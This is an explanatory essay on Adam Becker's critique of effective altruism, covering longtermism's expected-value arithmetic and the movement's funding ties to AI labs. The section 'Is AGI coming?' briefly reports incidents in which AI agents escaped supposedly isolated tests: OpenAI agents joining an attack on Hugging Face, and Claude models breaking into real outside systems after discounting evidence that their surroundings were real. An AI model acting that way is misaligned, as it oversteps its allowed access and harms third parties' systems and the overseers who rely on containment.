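# Adam Becker on effective altruism, its funding of AI safety, and the FTX collapse

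## Effective altruism and Becker's book

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to work out how to benefit others most, and then act on the answer. It developed in the late 2000s, chiefly around Oxford and the San Francisco Bay Area. Its early members worked mostly on extreme poverty, disease and factory farming, but a large part of the movement later turned to the danger that advanced AI might wipe out humanity. The astrophysicist and science journalist Adam Becker attacks this shift and its funding in *More Everything Forever* (2025), a book about the futures that technology billionaires promise. Effective altruists have answered him, and much of the argument is about whether the movement's institutions serve their wealthy funders and about FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was among the movement's biggest donors until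 the company collapsed in November 2022.

### What effective altruists believe and do

The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell (2023), in *Why Not Effective Altruism?*, defines effective altruism as "trying to find the best ways of helping others" and putting them into practice, and asks who could be against that. The idea becomes more demanding because effective altruists also hold that everyone's well-being counts equally, wherever they live, and that a donor should compare ways of helping and choose the better one, even when both are good.

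The first commitment owes a lot to the Australian philosopher Peter Singer, who argued in a 1972 essay that someone who passes a drowning child ought to wade in to help, even if it ruins their clothes. He also argued that distance makes no moral difference, so people in rich countries owe similar help to strangers dying of poverty. The second is more a habit of comparing how much good different efforts do for the money. In *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology*, a review of Becker's book, the political scientist Henry Farrell (2025) gives the usual example of mosquito nets, which are dull but may save more lives than flashier and costlier schemes.

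Effective altruists often compare whole causes by asking how much good it would do to solve the problem, how much of it extra money or work would solve, and how much other people already spend on it. They call these importance, tractability and neglectedness. A donor who funds malaria nets, for example, is supposed to switch if convinced that another problem scores higher. This rule let people leave global health for AI without thinking that they had left the movement.

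Critics and sympathisers disagree about how much moral philosophy effective altruism involves. Farrell calls it an offshoot of utilitarianism, the view that we should promote the greatest good of the greatest number. Alice Crary (2023), in *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, calls it a philanthropic programme inspired by utilitarianism. William MacAskill, the movement's best-known philosopher, has defended a looser version, in which people try to do the most good they can with whatever they have set aside for the purpose, without violating other obligations. A Christian or a Kantian could accept this version. The difference matters for Becker's case because an objection to utilitarianism applies only in part to the looser version.

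Effective altruism's founding organisations started between 2007 and 2011. Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, who had worked in finance, started GiveWell in 2007 to research charities and recommend the few that do the most good per dollar. In 2009 Toby Ord, an Australian philosopher at Oxford, and MacAskill, then a graduate student there, launched Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to effective charities. MacAskill and Benjamin Todd founded 80,000 Hours in 2011 to advise people on careers. Its name is the number of hours in a working life of 40 years, at 50 weeks a year and 40 hours a week. That same year the two Oxford groups set up an umbrella body and voted to call it the Centre for Effective Altruism, which gave the movement its name. According to Crary, the enterprise began with modest funds, several of its offshoots became multi-million-dollar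 organisations, and the groups around it came to direct more than $400 million a year. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that began as a project inside GiveWell, renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

A third strand of the movement was older than its name. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, initially for three years, according to the institute's *FHI Final Report*, and Ord was among its researchers. In California, the Singularity Institute worked on the dangers of AI, and members of an online forum called LessWrong practised what they called rationalism, trying to reason better with the help of probability theory. These people mixed with the charity evaluators and the pledgers from early on. So although the movement's public focus in its first years was on poverty and animals, some people within it were already worried about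 AI before its donors were rich.

*Earning to give* means taking a highly paid job to donate much of the income. For example, a graduate who would have been an average aid worker might instead become a trader and pay the wages of three. Bankman-Fried became the most famous person to try it.

*Expected value* is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose one grant will certainly save 10 lives, and another has a 1 per cent chance of saving 2,000 lives and a 99 per cent chance of saving none. Their expected values are 10 and 20 lives saved. Someone who goes by expected value alone picks the second grant, even though it will probably save nobody.

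*Longtermism* is the view that making the distant future go better should be among our most important moral aims today. A longtermist might, for instance, fund defences against a pandemic that could end humanity before funding bed nets that would save children this year. The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson states a stronger version in *How to neglect the long term*, that in at least some of our most important decisions, what is best for the long-term future determines which option is morally best. One can accept the first claim and reject the second, and many people who think their great-grandchildren matter would not let those descendants' interests settle such decisions.

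An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's potential, such as under a global dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow. *AI safety* is research and policy work meant to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, such as an experiment testing whether a model behaves differently when it seems to be unobserved. Much of this work is preparation for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities, though definitions vary.

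Combining expected value with longtermism tends to lead people to focus on existential risk. If an enormous number of people could live in the future, even a tiny cut in the chance of extinction has a huge expected value. Becker thinks this arithmetic goes badly wrong.

### Becker and "technological salvation"

Becker trained as a physicist. According to his website, his doctorate in computational cosmology at the University of Michigan examined how much the present arrangement of matter can reveal about its arrangement in the early universe. He had also studied philosophy of science as an undergraduate. He told Justin Hendrix (2025), in *Adam Becker Takes Aim at Silicon Valley Nonsense*, that he knew even before the doctorate that he would probably not stay in academia, and he went into science journalism. His first book, *What Is Real?* (2018), is about the long dispute over what quantum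 physics means. A Washington Post reviewer, whom Becker quotes in his *Portfolio*, read the book as an attempt to show that the dominant interpretation of quantum theory owed its influence to historical accident. Becker makes a somewhat similar argument in *More Everything Forever*, where he contends that a confident group holds its view of the world for reasons other than the evidence.

Becker criticizes what he calls the "ideology of technological salvation", which he sums up, in a line Farrell quotes, as "align the AI, avert the apocalypse, and technology will handle the rest". According to this ideology, a superintelligent AI will cure death, end scarcity and carry trillions of people into space. Becker says that there is no good evidence that these things will happen, and that the worst problems people now face, including global warming, inequality and the threat of nuclear war, are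 "social problems requiring social solutions". Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has suggested that a superintelligence could work out how to make clean energy cheaply and capture carbon at planetary scale. In the interview with Hendrix, Becker answered that the world already has most of the technology it needs to deal with climate change but lacks the political will to use it.

Becker's training as a cosmologist is most useful when he writes about growth. Energy use that rises by a fixed percentage each year grows exponentially, and at 3 per cent it doubles about every 23 years. In *What Happens to a Power Fantasy Deferred?*, the legal scholar Rebecca Tushnet (2026) highlights his calculation that, if energy use keeps growing at its present rate, humanity would in 3,700 years be using the output of every star in the observable universe. This is a good argument against anyone who wants growth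 to go on for ever, but it has little bearing on what AI might do in the next ten years. On that question, as on charity finance, a cosmologist has no special authority, so Becker has to be judged as a reporter.

Becker told Benjamin Riley, in *More Everything Forever, MORE MORE MORE!*, that he thinks most of these people are true believers. His view is milder than that of the British publisher of *More Everything Forever*, which advertises the exposure of "a cynical power grab". He named Eliezer Yudkowsky, a central figure in the rationalist community who warns that AI may kill everyone, and Ray Kurzweil, the futurist who predicts that humans will merge with machines. He was less sure about the billionaires. He described something closer to self-deception to Hendrix, saying that they have found a way of looking at the world that convinces them of "a happy alignment between their own interests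 and the interests of humanity".

This makes the charge harder to rebut, because showing that someone means well is no defence. It also makes the charge harder to prove, because a donor who sincerely holds a convenient belief looks, from outside, much like one who sincerely holds a true belief. Telling them apart requires looking at cases where the donor's interest conflicts with the stated mission.

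Becker is also open about his opposition to billionaires. Hendrix quotes a line from the end of the book, "eliminating billionaires would also be an investment in the political stability" on which prosperity depends. A reader who thinks nobody should have a billion dollars will be uneasy about a charity funded by such fortunes, however well it spends the money. That objection is respectable, but it differs from the claim that donors make the charity serve their own interests.

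### Where effective altruism comes in

Becker's book about people who expect AI to save them also covers effective altruism, a movement best known for its fear of AI. He treats the hope and the fear as one belief. Both rest on the assumption that superintelligence is coming and will decide everything, and he argues that both draw attention away from problems like climate change. In *Book Review*, an enthusiastic review, the political scientist Dave Karpf describes the book as a study of mutual support between thinkers such as Yudkowsky, Bostrom, Kurzweil, MacAskill and Ord and rich men such as Elon Musk, Peter Thiel, Altman and Bankman-Fried. Truthdig's review, *The Mad Religion of Technological Salvation*, adds Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook who has paid for much of the longtermists' work.

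Effective altruists appear in several parts of the book, but mainly in chapter 4, "The Ethicist at the End of the Universe". The fullest account of how Becker researched the chapter comes from a critic, Manuel Del Río Rodríguez (2025), in *More Everything Forever—a new book critique of EA*, a summary posted on the EA Forum, the movement's own discussion site. Becker visited Trajan House, the Oxford building that then housed the Centre for Effective Altruism, the Future of Humanity Institute and other groups. He found a cross between an academic centre and a start-up, with a vegan cafeteria, snack bars, a gym and expensive furniture. He also interviewed Ord and Anders Sandberg, a researcher at the institute who wears a medallion with instructions for freezing his body after death, but not MacAskill. Del Río Rodríguez disagrees with Becker about nearly everything, so the summary's judgements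 call for more caution than its account of whom Becker interviewed.

The gap matters because MacAskill wrote one of the two books that Becker criticizes in the chapter and was the philosopher closest to Bankman-Fried. On both subjects, Becker had to work from the public record. For expert opinion he turned largely to people who already had doubts, such as the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell on surveys about AI risk and the philosopher David Thorstad on longtermism. Del Río Rodríguez takes Thorstad to be the chapter's main source. Thorstad knows the longtermist literature well, and a critic may reasonably draw on people who agree with him, but the chapter is one-sided.

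Becker told Hendrix that he handed in his final edits two or three days before the US election of November 2024. After that he could change only a few words, such as those describing JD Vance as a candidate rather than the vice president-elect. The book, which Basic Books published on 22 April 2025, covers nothing later. Its account of AI has become outdated faster than its account of philanthropy. Ashley Yeager, in Science News' *Tech billionaires' vision of an AI-dominated future is flawed — and dangerous*, retells a passage in which Becker got an answer from ChatGPT that one can see the Eiffel Tower and the skyscrapers of Dubai from Spain. Chatbots did make such mistakes, but those mistakes are a poor guide to the systems of late 2026.

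The press mostly liked the book. Jennifer Szalai of the New York Times called it "smart and wonderfully readable", and Kirkus named it one of the best books of 2025. Tushnet was still recommending it in November 2026 as a tour of "the dumb things that rich white men in Silicon Valley believe". John Kaag, in an Atlantic review excerpted on the aggregator Book Marks, thought Becker was at his sharpest on longtermism and called the book a needed reality check. But he wondered whether the argument sometimes goes too far, writing that most technologists are not "as blithe or blinkered as Becker sometimes seems to suggest".

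## What Becker says about the movement's ideas, and how effective altruists answered

### From malaria nets to AI

In 2011 the Giving What We Can pledge was still a promise to fight poverty in developing countries. MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism* (2022) reported that longtermism had moved from the movement's fringes to its forefront, and that a growing number of members put work on AI and biological threats ahead of mosquito nets.

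*Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of 'doing good'* (Gleiberman, 2023) lists most of the steps in between. Open Philanthropy began inside GiveWell in September 2011 as a search for unproven projects that might have huge benefits. It took its new name in 2014 and made AI safety a priority in 2016. The same year, 80,000 Hours put AI and other existential risks at the top of its list of the world's most pressing problems, and they were still there in 2022. Ord published *The Precipice*, about existential risk, in 2020, and MacAskill published *What We Owe the Future*, a defence of longtermism, in 2022. When students at the University of Pennsylvania revived their effective altruism club, 34th Street Magazine's *Saving Everyone, Everywhere, Across Space and Time* (2026) presented college effective altruists as people determined to save humanity from AI.

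Becker attributes the turn partly to what he described to Hendrix as a "will to quantify", a habit of suspecting that whatever can't be counted doesn't matter. Most lives are in the future, so people who count lives end up focusing on the future. According to Del Río Rodríguez's summary of the end of the chapter, Becker also thinks that effective altruists are afraid of death and dream of filling the universe with people before it runs down. And he told Riley that people in power always find stories that make their power look natural. The first explanation is the most plausible. Fear of death may well explain why Sandberg wears a cryonics medallion, but it doesn't explain well why someone who used to give to malaria charities changed their mind after reading an argument about extinction.

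Mollie Gleiberman, a doctoral researcher at the University of Antwerp, thinks there was hardly a turn. Gleiberman spent four years reading what effective altruists wrote online, without interviewing them, and drew on 4,836 documents for the paper. Gleiberman argues that from the beginning the movement spoke to the public about global poverty, while committed members discussed AI and existential risk among themselves. Ord was already a researcher at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute in 2007, when he had the idea for Giving What We Can, and Bostrom helped design the group's first logo. Nick Beckstead, who co-founded the first American chapter in 2010, talked to reporters about poverty while writing a dissertation on the overwhelming importance of the far future. In 2012 MacAskill wrote approvingly that new effective altruists tended to start with poverty or animals and were often convinced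 later by the arguments about existential risk.

In a companion paper, *Effective Altruism: Doing transhumanism better* (2023), Gleiberman calls the movement a "Trojan horse" for transhumanism, the project of using technology to overcome human limits such as ageing and death. Crary also traces the movement's roots to transhumanism in *Doing Good in an Age of Big Tech and Declining Democracy* (2026). Bostrom joined a transhumanist email list as a graduate student, co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, and coined the term "existential risk" in 2002.

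The dates are convincing. The Trojan horse comparison is less so, because effective altruists posted their plans on a public forum. MacAskill's 2012 remark could describe a recruiting funnel, but it could equally describe people being persuaded by an argument, and Gleiberman accepts that effective altruists sincerely believe they are doing good. The dates rule out the simple story that billionaires' money created the interest in AI in a movement devoted to poverty, but the money may still explain how large that interest grew.

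### Sums with very small numbers

In 2003, Bostrom calculated that if humanity colonised our local supercluster of galaxies one second sooner, more than 10^29 (a one followed by 29 zeros) additional people could live. But he thought ensuring that colonisation happened at all mattered more than speed, so he argued that a utilitarian should above all reduce existential risk.

Becker's main objection is that nobody knows the probabilities used in such calculations. In a passage Karpf quotes, Becker writes that longtermist arguments "fall apart if those probabilities are wrong" and that the estimates have very little basis.

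Suppose that 10^16 people will live in the future if humanity survives, and that a $100 million grant for AI safety cuts the chance of extinction by 10^-10, or one in ten billion. The expected number of lives saved is 10^16 × 10^-10, or one million. If the grant cuts the chance by only 10^-12, or one in a trillion, the expected number falls to 10,000.

MIT Technology Review reported GiveWell's calculation that the $187 million it directed to malaria nets and medicine in 2021 would save over 36,000 lives. At that rate, $100 million would save about 19,000. The AI grant is therefore about fifty times as good as the nets and medicine on the first guess, and about half as good on the second. No experiment could show which guess is right, and humanity has never gone extinct, so there is no record to consult. A researcher's certainty that a grant helped by one part in ten billion rather than one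 part in a trillion is only a feeling.

This is a strong objection to sums of this size, but it works less well against bigger ones. According to *Philosophy Against the Present*, an essay critical of longtermism, Hilary Greaves and MacAskill assumed 10^24 future lives and a 0.001 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe in the coming century. If a grant removed a thousandth of that danger, it would save 10^16 lives in expectation. Even if that estimate were a billion times too high, the grant would still easily beat the malaria nets. The number of future people is so large that almost no evidence about the grant could change the answer, which is the opposite problem to instability.

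Philosophers call this kind of problem Pascal's mugging. A stranger asks for your wallet and promises an astronomical reward tomorrow. You think he is lying, but if the reward is big enough, any chance above zero that he is honest makes handing over the wallet the better bet. Critics had raised this problem with longtermism before Becker. Current Affairs' *The Dangerous Ideas of "Longtermism" and "Existential Risk"* (2021) made a similar calculation, in which a tiny chance of helping 10^23 future people outweighed lifting a billion living people out of extreme poverty. It also quoted Greaves and MacAskill's remark that short-run effects "act as little more than tie-breakers".

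Even Del Río Rodríguez shares Becker's dislike of Pascalian muggings, and thinks they are rather hard to avoid for anyone who combines utilitarianism with what the review calls "bullshit probabilities". The review's only defence is that other moral theories also run into trouble when the numbers are large. Most people think it is wrong to kill one person to save five, but they are less sure when killing one would save 100,000.

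A better reply is that many people who worry about AI don't think the probabilities are tiny. In *The Precipice*, Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next century at one in six. Someone who accepts that estimate can find the danger urgent for the sake of the eight billion people alive now, without counting trillions of future people. A given grant may still reduce the danger by only a minute amount. But Becker's objection to small probabilities doesn't answer Ord, so he has to dispute the one-in-six estimate itself.

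Becker relies mostly on Melanie Mitchell's criticism of surveys about AI risk. She objects that they leave AGI undefined, sample unrepresentative groups, and collect guesses that have nothing like the evidence behind climate science. These are good reasons to distrust a precise estimate of the risk, but much weaker reasons to think the risk is low, because a badly designed survey can err in either direction.

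### Surviving for a billion years

David Thorstad's argument is more damaging because it starts from the longtermists' own pessimism. If the risk stays at Ord's one in six in every later century, humanity can expect to survive about five more centuries. Eliminating this century's risk completely would raise that to about six. The extra century is well worth having, but far fewer than 10^16 people would live in it.

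A longtermist who thinks the present is very dangerous must also think the future will be very safe. *Space settlement and the time of perils*, a critique of Thorstad on the EA Forum, explains that existential risk could still deserve priority if we are living through a "time of perils" after which the danger falls sharply. Thorstad doubts this. He says that for humanity to last a billion years, the average annual risk of extinction must be no higher than about one in a billion. Even at that level, the chance of lasting that long is only about 37 per cent. At an annual risk of one in a million, the chance is effectively zero.

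Some longtermists hope that a well-designed superintelligence would push the risk this low by foreseeing and preventing nearly every danger. Thorstad calls this idea "gag-inducingly counterintuitive" in a passage of Becker's chapter that Del Río Rodríguez quotes in the discussion.

A commenter in the thread under the review answered by imagining that humanity has several self-sustaining settlements, perhaps on different planets, each with a 10^-5 chance of dying out in any year. If their fates are independent, the chance that all n settlements die out in the same year is 10^(-5n). For two settlements that is 10^-10, or one in ten billion, which already more than meets Thorstad's requirement. For three it is 10^-15.

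The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion depends on the risks to each settlement being "independent", meaning that the death of one makes the death of another no more likely. War between planets could violate that assumption, and so could a hostile AI that travels. If there were just a one-in-ten-million chance each year of an event that destroys everything at once, even a thousand settlements would have only about an e^-100 chance of surviving for a billion years, which is effectively zero. The critique of Thorstad on the EA Forum reports a similar worry, that dangerous information could reach distant settlements even if weapons couldn't.

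The second assumption is that people replace settlements that fail. Without replacement, humanity could end as settlements failed one at a time. The last of ten independent settlements with these odds would then fail after about 290,000 years on average, far short of a billion.

The commenter saw both difficulties and replied that an advanced civilisation could probably found new settlements within a few years, and that the danger from a hostile AI would either come true or fade within a few centuries. The commenter also thought that Thorstad was broadly sympathetic to the point about many planets, and that he mainly doubted that we would get that far or that AI would let us. That seems about right. A civilisation spread across the stars could have a risk of one in a billion, and Thorstad is too quick to dismiss that figure if he means that no civilisation could reach it. Whether ours will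 is another guess of the kind Becker complained about.

Effective altruists disagree about how useful settling space would be. Chris, in *Security Among The Stars*, argues that settlement done right could add a lot of security at a manageable cost. A commenter there reasonably asked for a comparison with self-sufficient shelters. Becker devotes a chapter to why Musk's plans for Mars won't work this century, but this leaves largely open whether people could settle space over the next million years.

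### Climate change

Becker thinks that Ord and MacAskill take global warming too lightly. Ord's one-in-six estimate covers all dangers combined. According to a commenter on the review, he puts the risk from climate change alone at 0.1 per cent over a century. MacAskill considers warming a serious problem for people alive today, but an existential threat only if it is extreme enough to destroy agriculture.

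According to Becker, both men are "out of step with the scientific mainstream opinion" about what extreme warming would do to civilisation. He says they fail to consider how it might combine with other dangers, and that they ignored experts, including some they had contacted themselves. He relies mainly on Andrew Watson and Luke Kemp. Kemp worked at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge and is himself a longtermist by some definitions, as MIT Technology Review noted, so at least part of the dispute is among people who study existential risk.

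Del Río Rodríguez checked the footnotes. The one for the claim about mainstream opinion cites a philosopher's review of *What We Owe the Future*, possibly by mistake. Another cites an article by Émile Torres, a prominent critic of longtermism, who had written to "a number of leading researchers". Neither source is a survey of climate scientists or a report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research. Becker may be right about what most experts think, but these sources are weak evidence for it.

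Becker's critics don't offer much evidence either. Del Río Rodríguez, a self-described "ignoramus" on the subject, says most climate scientists do not predict human extinction, even from extreme warming. One commenter thought Ord's 0.1 per cent was, if anything, far above the extinction risk the median expert would give. Another objected that extinction is the wrong thing to ask about, because Ord's term also covers a collapse from which people never rebuild an industrial society, which could be much more likely.

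A third commenter, who had talked to people involved with the IPCC, took Becker's side. These people expected the world economy to shrink against everyone's wishes unless emissions came down soon. The commenter suspected that effective altruists were applying a double standard by trusting AI experts' fears more than climate experts'. Nobody in the thread could point to a survey asking climate scientists for the probability of an existential catastrophe, though such a survey wouldn't help much if Mitchell is right about surveys of this kind.

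Becker's second complaint is about values. He says that once longtermists call a threat existential, no lesser threat in the present can outweigh it. Del Río Rodríguez accepts something close to this and sees nothing wrong with it. The commenter who had defended space settlements replied that the conclusion doesn't follow at all, and that effective altruists should stop saying it.

The argument reaches Becker's conclusion from longtermist premises. Suppose that each year brings a 0.1 per cent chance of a disaster that sets humanity back to pre-1945 technology, and that we need another 80 years to build a civilisation that can survive on several planets. Our chance of building it is 0.999^80, or about 92 per cent. Survivors of such a disaster would progress more slowly, because we have already burned much of the coal and oil they would need. If they need 320 years, their chance is about 73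 per cent. If they need 1,600, it is about 20 per cent. A disaster that kills only a fraction of humanity would therefore destroy between a fifth and three quarters of our long-term prospects.

On these numbers, a lesser catastrophe is at least a tenth as bad as extinction, so it deserves as much attention as AI if it is ten times as likely as extinction from AI. The commenter thought one could argue that extreme climate change is that likely. These inputs are also guesses, as the commenter said, but a longtermist who ranks AI far above climate change has to defend the guesses behind that ranking. It isn't enough to point out that some people will survive warming.

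### Politics, and the good that the book leaves out

Becker thinks the gravest dangers are political, so he told Hendrix that a superintelligence could solve global warming only by taking over the world. This is too strong, because voters give up less when clean energy is cheap, which makes political agreement easier. But he is surely right that no machine can negotiate a disarmament treaty on behalf of governments that don't want one.

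Oddly, Becker's own chapter describes a lot of political activity by effective altruists. It covers their links with the RAND Corporation and a Washington think tank on emerging technology, and Carrick Flynn's failed 2022 run for Congress, in which he campaigned on preparing for pandemics. Its account of the movement's influence ends with a 2023 statement, signed by Ord and MacAskill among many others, that the world should treat extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. This activity shows that effective altruists recognize that politics matters, but Becker dislikes that they lobby about AI and pandemics instead of inequality.

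In a 2018 interview, MacAskill replied that he would need an argument that some particular way of opposing inequality was the best thing to do. But as the sums above show, the movement funds AI safety on the strength of guessed probabilities, so it can hardly turn down political reform because reform's effects are hard to measure.

Del Río Rodríguez is more convincing about what the chapter omits. The chapter says little about malaria nets, cash transfers to poor families, or the donations of ordinary members. It doesn't mention that MacAskill and Ord give away up to 50 and 30 per cent of their incomes respectively, which is unusual among moral philosophers. The founders' generosity doesn't make longtermism true. But Becker advises helping living people whose needs are certain, and readers should know that part of the movement he attacks has been doing that since 2007.

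The review also accuses Becker of attacking a naive utilitarianism that few people hold. Becker calls utilitarianism "ethical Taylorism", after the engineer who timed factory workers with a stopwatch, and links it to Lenin and Mao, for whom the end justified the means. Del Río Rodríguez replies that nearly all utilitarians want people to follow rules and be honest, since breaking promises whenever a calculation seems to favour it usually turns out badly. This accurately describes what utilitarian philosophers write. Bankman-Fried's case is relevant to the separate question of whether all effective altruists who worked as traders behaved that way.

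Effective altruists and rationalists have written few detailed replies to the book. The fullest is by Del Río Rodríguez, who disclaims the label "effective altruist" and suggests "Uneffective Egoist" instead. Del Río Rodríguez thinks the movement has already answered this left-wing critique many times and that little would come of doing it again. That may explain why there are so few replies, but it doesn't much help readers who first meet the critique in Becker's book.

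### Is AGI coming?

Much of this depends on a premise that Becker stated to Hendrix in April 2025: "AGI is not coming in the way that they think it is." He predicted that companies would claim to have it and that it would "suck". He was more careful with Riley, saying that he considered the ideas of intelligence behind the attempt to build AI naive, but did not consider the attempt itself foolish or doomed. Events in 2026 have weakened the blunter claim. In November Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs that settled VP ≠ VNP, a problem about the limits of computation that had been open since the late 1970s, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported. The same month the research group Epoch AI found that none of six recent models met the standard it expects of its own staff on any task drawn from its work, so Becker can fairly say that a machine with the full range of human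 abilities has not arrived. But AI can now be dangerous without that full range. In August the evaluator METR reported that about 700 OpenAI agents had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during what was meant to be an isolated test. In September Anthropic described four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests, after a configuration error had connected them to the internet, and judged that the models had recklessly discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. None of this makes an interstellar paradise or human extinction likely, but someone can now support AI safety work because of what has already happened to living people's computers, without relying on a calculation that multiplies by 10^16.

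## Whether the movement's institutions serve wealthy donors

Much of the money for AI safety comes from people who got rich in technology, and more of it may soon come from people who got rich in AI. Becker thinks this kind of wealth distorts people's thinking, leading tech billionaires to see a "happy alignment" between their interests and everyone else's. In the interview with Hendrix, he gave the example of Musk, who he thinks talks about saving the world while enriching himself. He was more willing to believe that Jeff Bezos is sincere, telling Riley that Bezos has been calling for space colonies since high school.

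None of this is about effective altruist charities. Becker's case against those is in chapter 4 of the book, which, in Del Río Rodríguez's summary, lists grants, think tanks, a candidate and a public statement to convey an "unholy marriage of good-doing with wealth". That phrase is a critic's gloss. Getting from Becker's view of billionaires to the claim that these charities serve them takes a further step, and the claim could mean any of four things:

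1. Donors favour moral theories that suit them.
2. Charities with few donors avoid offending them.
3. Giving lends donors a moral standing they would otherwise lack.
4. Remedies that would hurt donors, such as taxing great wealth, drop off the agenda.

These can come apart. A charity might criticise its donors freely and still improve their reputations.

### The grants and political ties

Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, set up Open Philanthropy to guide their giving. According to *Giving in the Light of Reason*, in Stanford Social Innovation Review, it became the movement's biggest funder and gave grants to nearly all of its best-known groups, including Giving What We Can and 80,000 Hours. Becker's most vivid example is Wytham Abbey, a manor house near Oxford. The charity that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism bought it as a conference centre in 2022, with about £15 million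 from Open Philanthropy, and put it up for sale in 2024. Conferences can be useful, but a movement devoted to comparing costs seems very unlikely to have chosen a manor house if it had been raising the money from thousands of small donors.

The Washington examples are about influence. In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $55 million over five years to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University. Its founding director, Jason Matheny, had longstanding ties to effective altruism and took over the RAND Corporation, a much older think tank, in 2022. Politico reported in 2023 that RAND had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year, and that its staff had helped draft President Biden's executive order on AI. The order required companies to report safety tests of their most powerful models to the government.

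Carrick Flynn had worked at the Georgetown think tank and the Future of Humanity Institute. When he ran for Congress in Oregon in 2022, a political committee funded mainly by Bankman-Fried spent over $10 million to support him, and he lost the Democratic primary badly. Open Philanthropy gave about $9 million in general support in 2022 and 2023 to the Center for AI Safety, which organised the 2023 statement on extinction. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. This fits Becker's argument, because the people selling the technology agreed with those warning about it on how important it was.

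An older grant raises the problem of conflicting interests more sharply. In 2017 Open Philanthropy promised $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a nonprofit, and Open Philanthropy's head, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy disclosed at the time that Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei, whose brother Dario worked at OpenAI. Fortune (2025) reported that Karnofsky stayed on the board until 2021 and that Anthropic had hired him. By the time he was hired, the Amodeis had co-founded Anthropic and Daniela, now his wife, was its president.

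The movement's leading funder had close personal ties to two of the companies whose products it feared, but those ties didn't stop its allies from challenging the companies. Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy and the Georgetown think tank, joined OpenAI's board in 2021 and voted in 2023 to remove Sam Altman, who returned within five days.

### Where Coefficient Giving's money comes from and goes

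Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, has directed more than $8 billion since 2014, as James Pollard (2026) reported in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Most of it came from Moskovitz and Tuna. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) puts the 2025 total at over $1 billion, including over $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures, the couple's foundation, so about four-fifths still came from one married couple. Ben Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, wrote that the organisation was on track to give away $2 billion in 2026.

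The share going to AI has grown quickly. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports commitments to AI safety of $168 million in 2024, $351 million in 2025 and an expected total of over $1 billion in 2026. That is roughly a quarter of all its giving in 2024 and a third in 2025, and it could be close to half in 2026. These shares are rough because a commitment can take years to pay out. Funding for preventing biological catastrophes is much smaller, at $65 million in 2025 and more than $150 million in roughly the first eight months of 2026.

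Coefficient, the movement's main funder, also raised its 2026 allocation for charities that GiveWell recommends from $175 million to $1 billion, nearly twice what it had directed to them over the previous decade. It is now spending about as much in 2026 on global health work such as malaria and vaccines as on AI. It also funds campaigns that press companies to treat farm animals better, and according to the CEO's letter, these grants have improved the lives of over 3 billion animals.

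### The fortunes made in AI

Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 at a record value of $1.5 trillion. Pollard reports that its seven co-founders have promised to give away 80 per cent of their equity, worth $112 billion at the listing price. That would leave them $28 billion, an average of $4 billion each. The company also plans to put 5 per cent of its shares, about $75 billion at that price, into a public benefit fund. According to Bradley Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, the fund will be a company that Anthropic wholly owns, and Anthropic says it won't use the shares for lobbying or political giving.

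Anthropic's 5,300 employees may matter as much to the movement as its founders. The company matched some early employees' donations three to one, and about half the staff take part in donation matching. Many of them can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that the leading American AI firms could add at least $37 billion a year to philanthropy. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, told Smith that about that much equals four or five Gates Foundations.

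Nobody knows how much of this will reach effective altruist groups. Pirate Wires' *Meet Effective Altruism's New Kingmakers* predicts that the new donors will turn to a few organisations close to the movement, such as Coefficient and Longview Philanthropy. Smith calls Coefficient a favourite of Anthropic's executives. Berger replied that "we're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation" and that he had basically no idea how much Anthropic's employees would give.

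Moskovitz was one of Anthropic's first investors and sat in on its board meetings without a vote. His stake would now be worth billions of dollars. In early 2025 he and Tuna moved it into a nonprofit so that they wouldn't personally profit, according to a New York Times report that Matrice Jacobine (2026) quotes in *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*. Their spokesman declined to name the nonprofit. The transfer addresses the concern about personal greed, but whoever runs the nonprofit will have more to give away if Anthropic's shares rise, and outsiders can't check what it funds.

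Most of the couple's wealth comes from Facebook, whose parent company, Meta, also builds AI. So they still have a personal stake in the industry, though not mainly through Anthropic.

### Do donors choose ideas that suit them?

The founders of Anthropic fit Becker's description best. They believed that AI was dangerous and that people who cared about safety should therefore build it. Acting on this belief made them billionaires, and they will remain so even if they keep their pledges. "Happy alignment" is a fair name for this. They may be right, but the belief should be checked twice because they profit from it.

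Becker's argument fits Moskovitz less well. On the day Anthropic went public, the Times quoted him as saying that AI is moving too fast and that "Anthropic and everyone else on the frontier should slow down". He and Tuna promised in 2010, before the term "effective altruism" existed, to give away most of their fortune. A theory that calls for restrictions on Meta would also be an odd choice if he wanted to protect his wealth.

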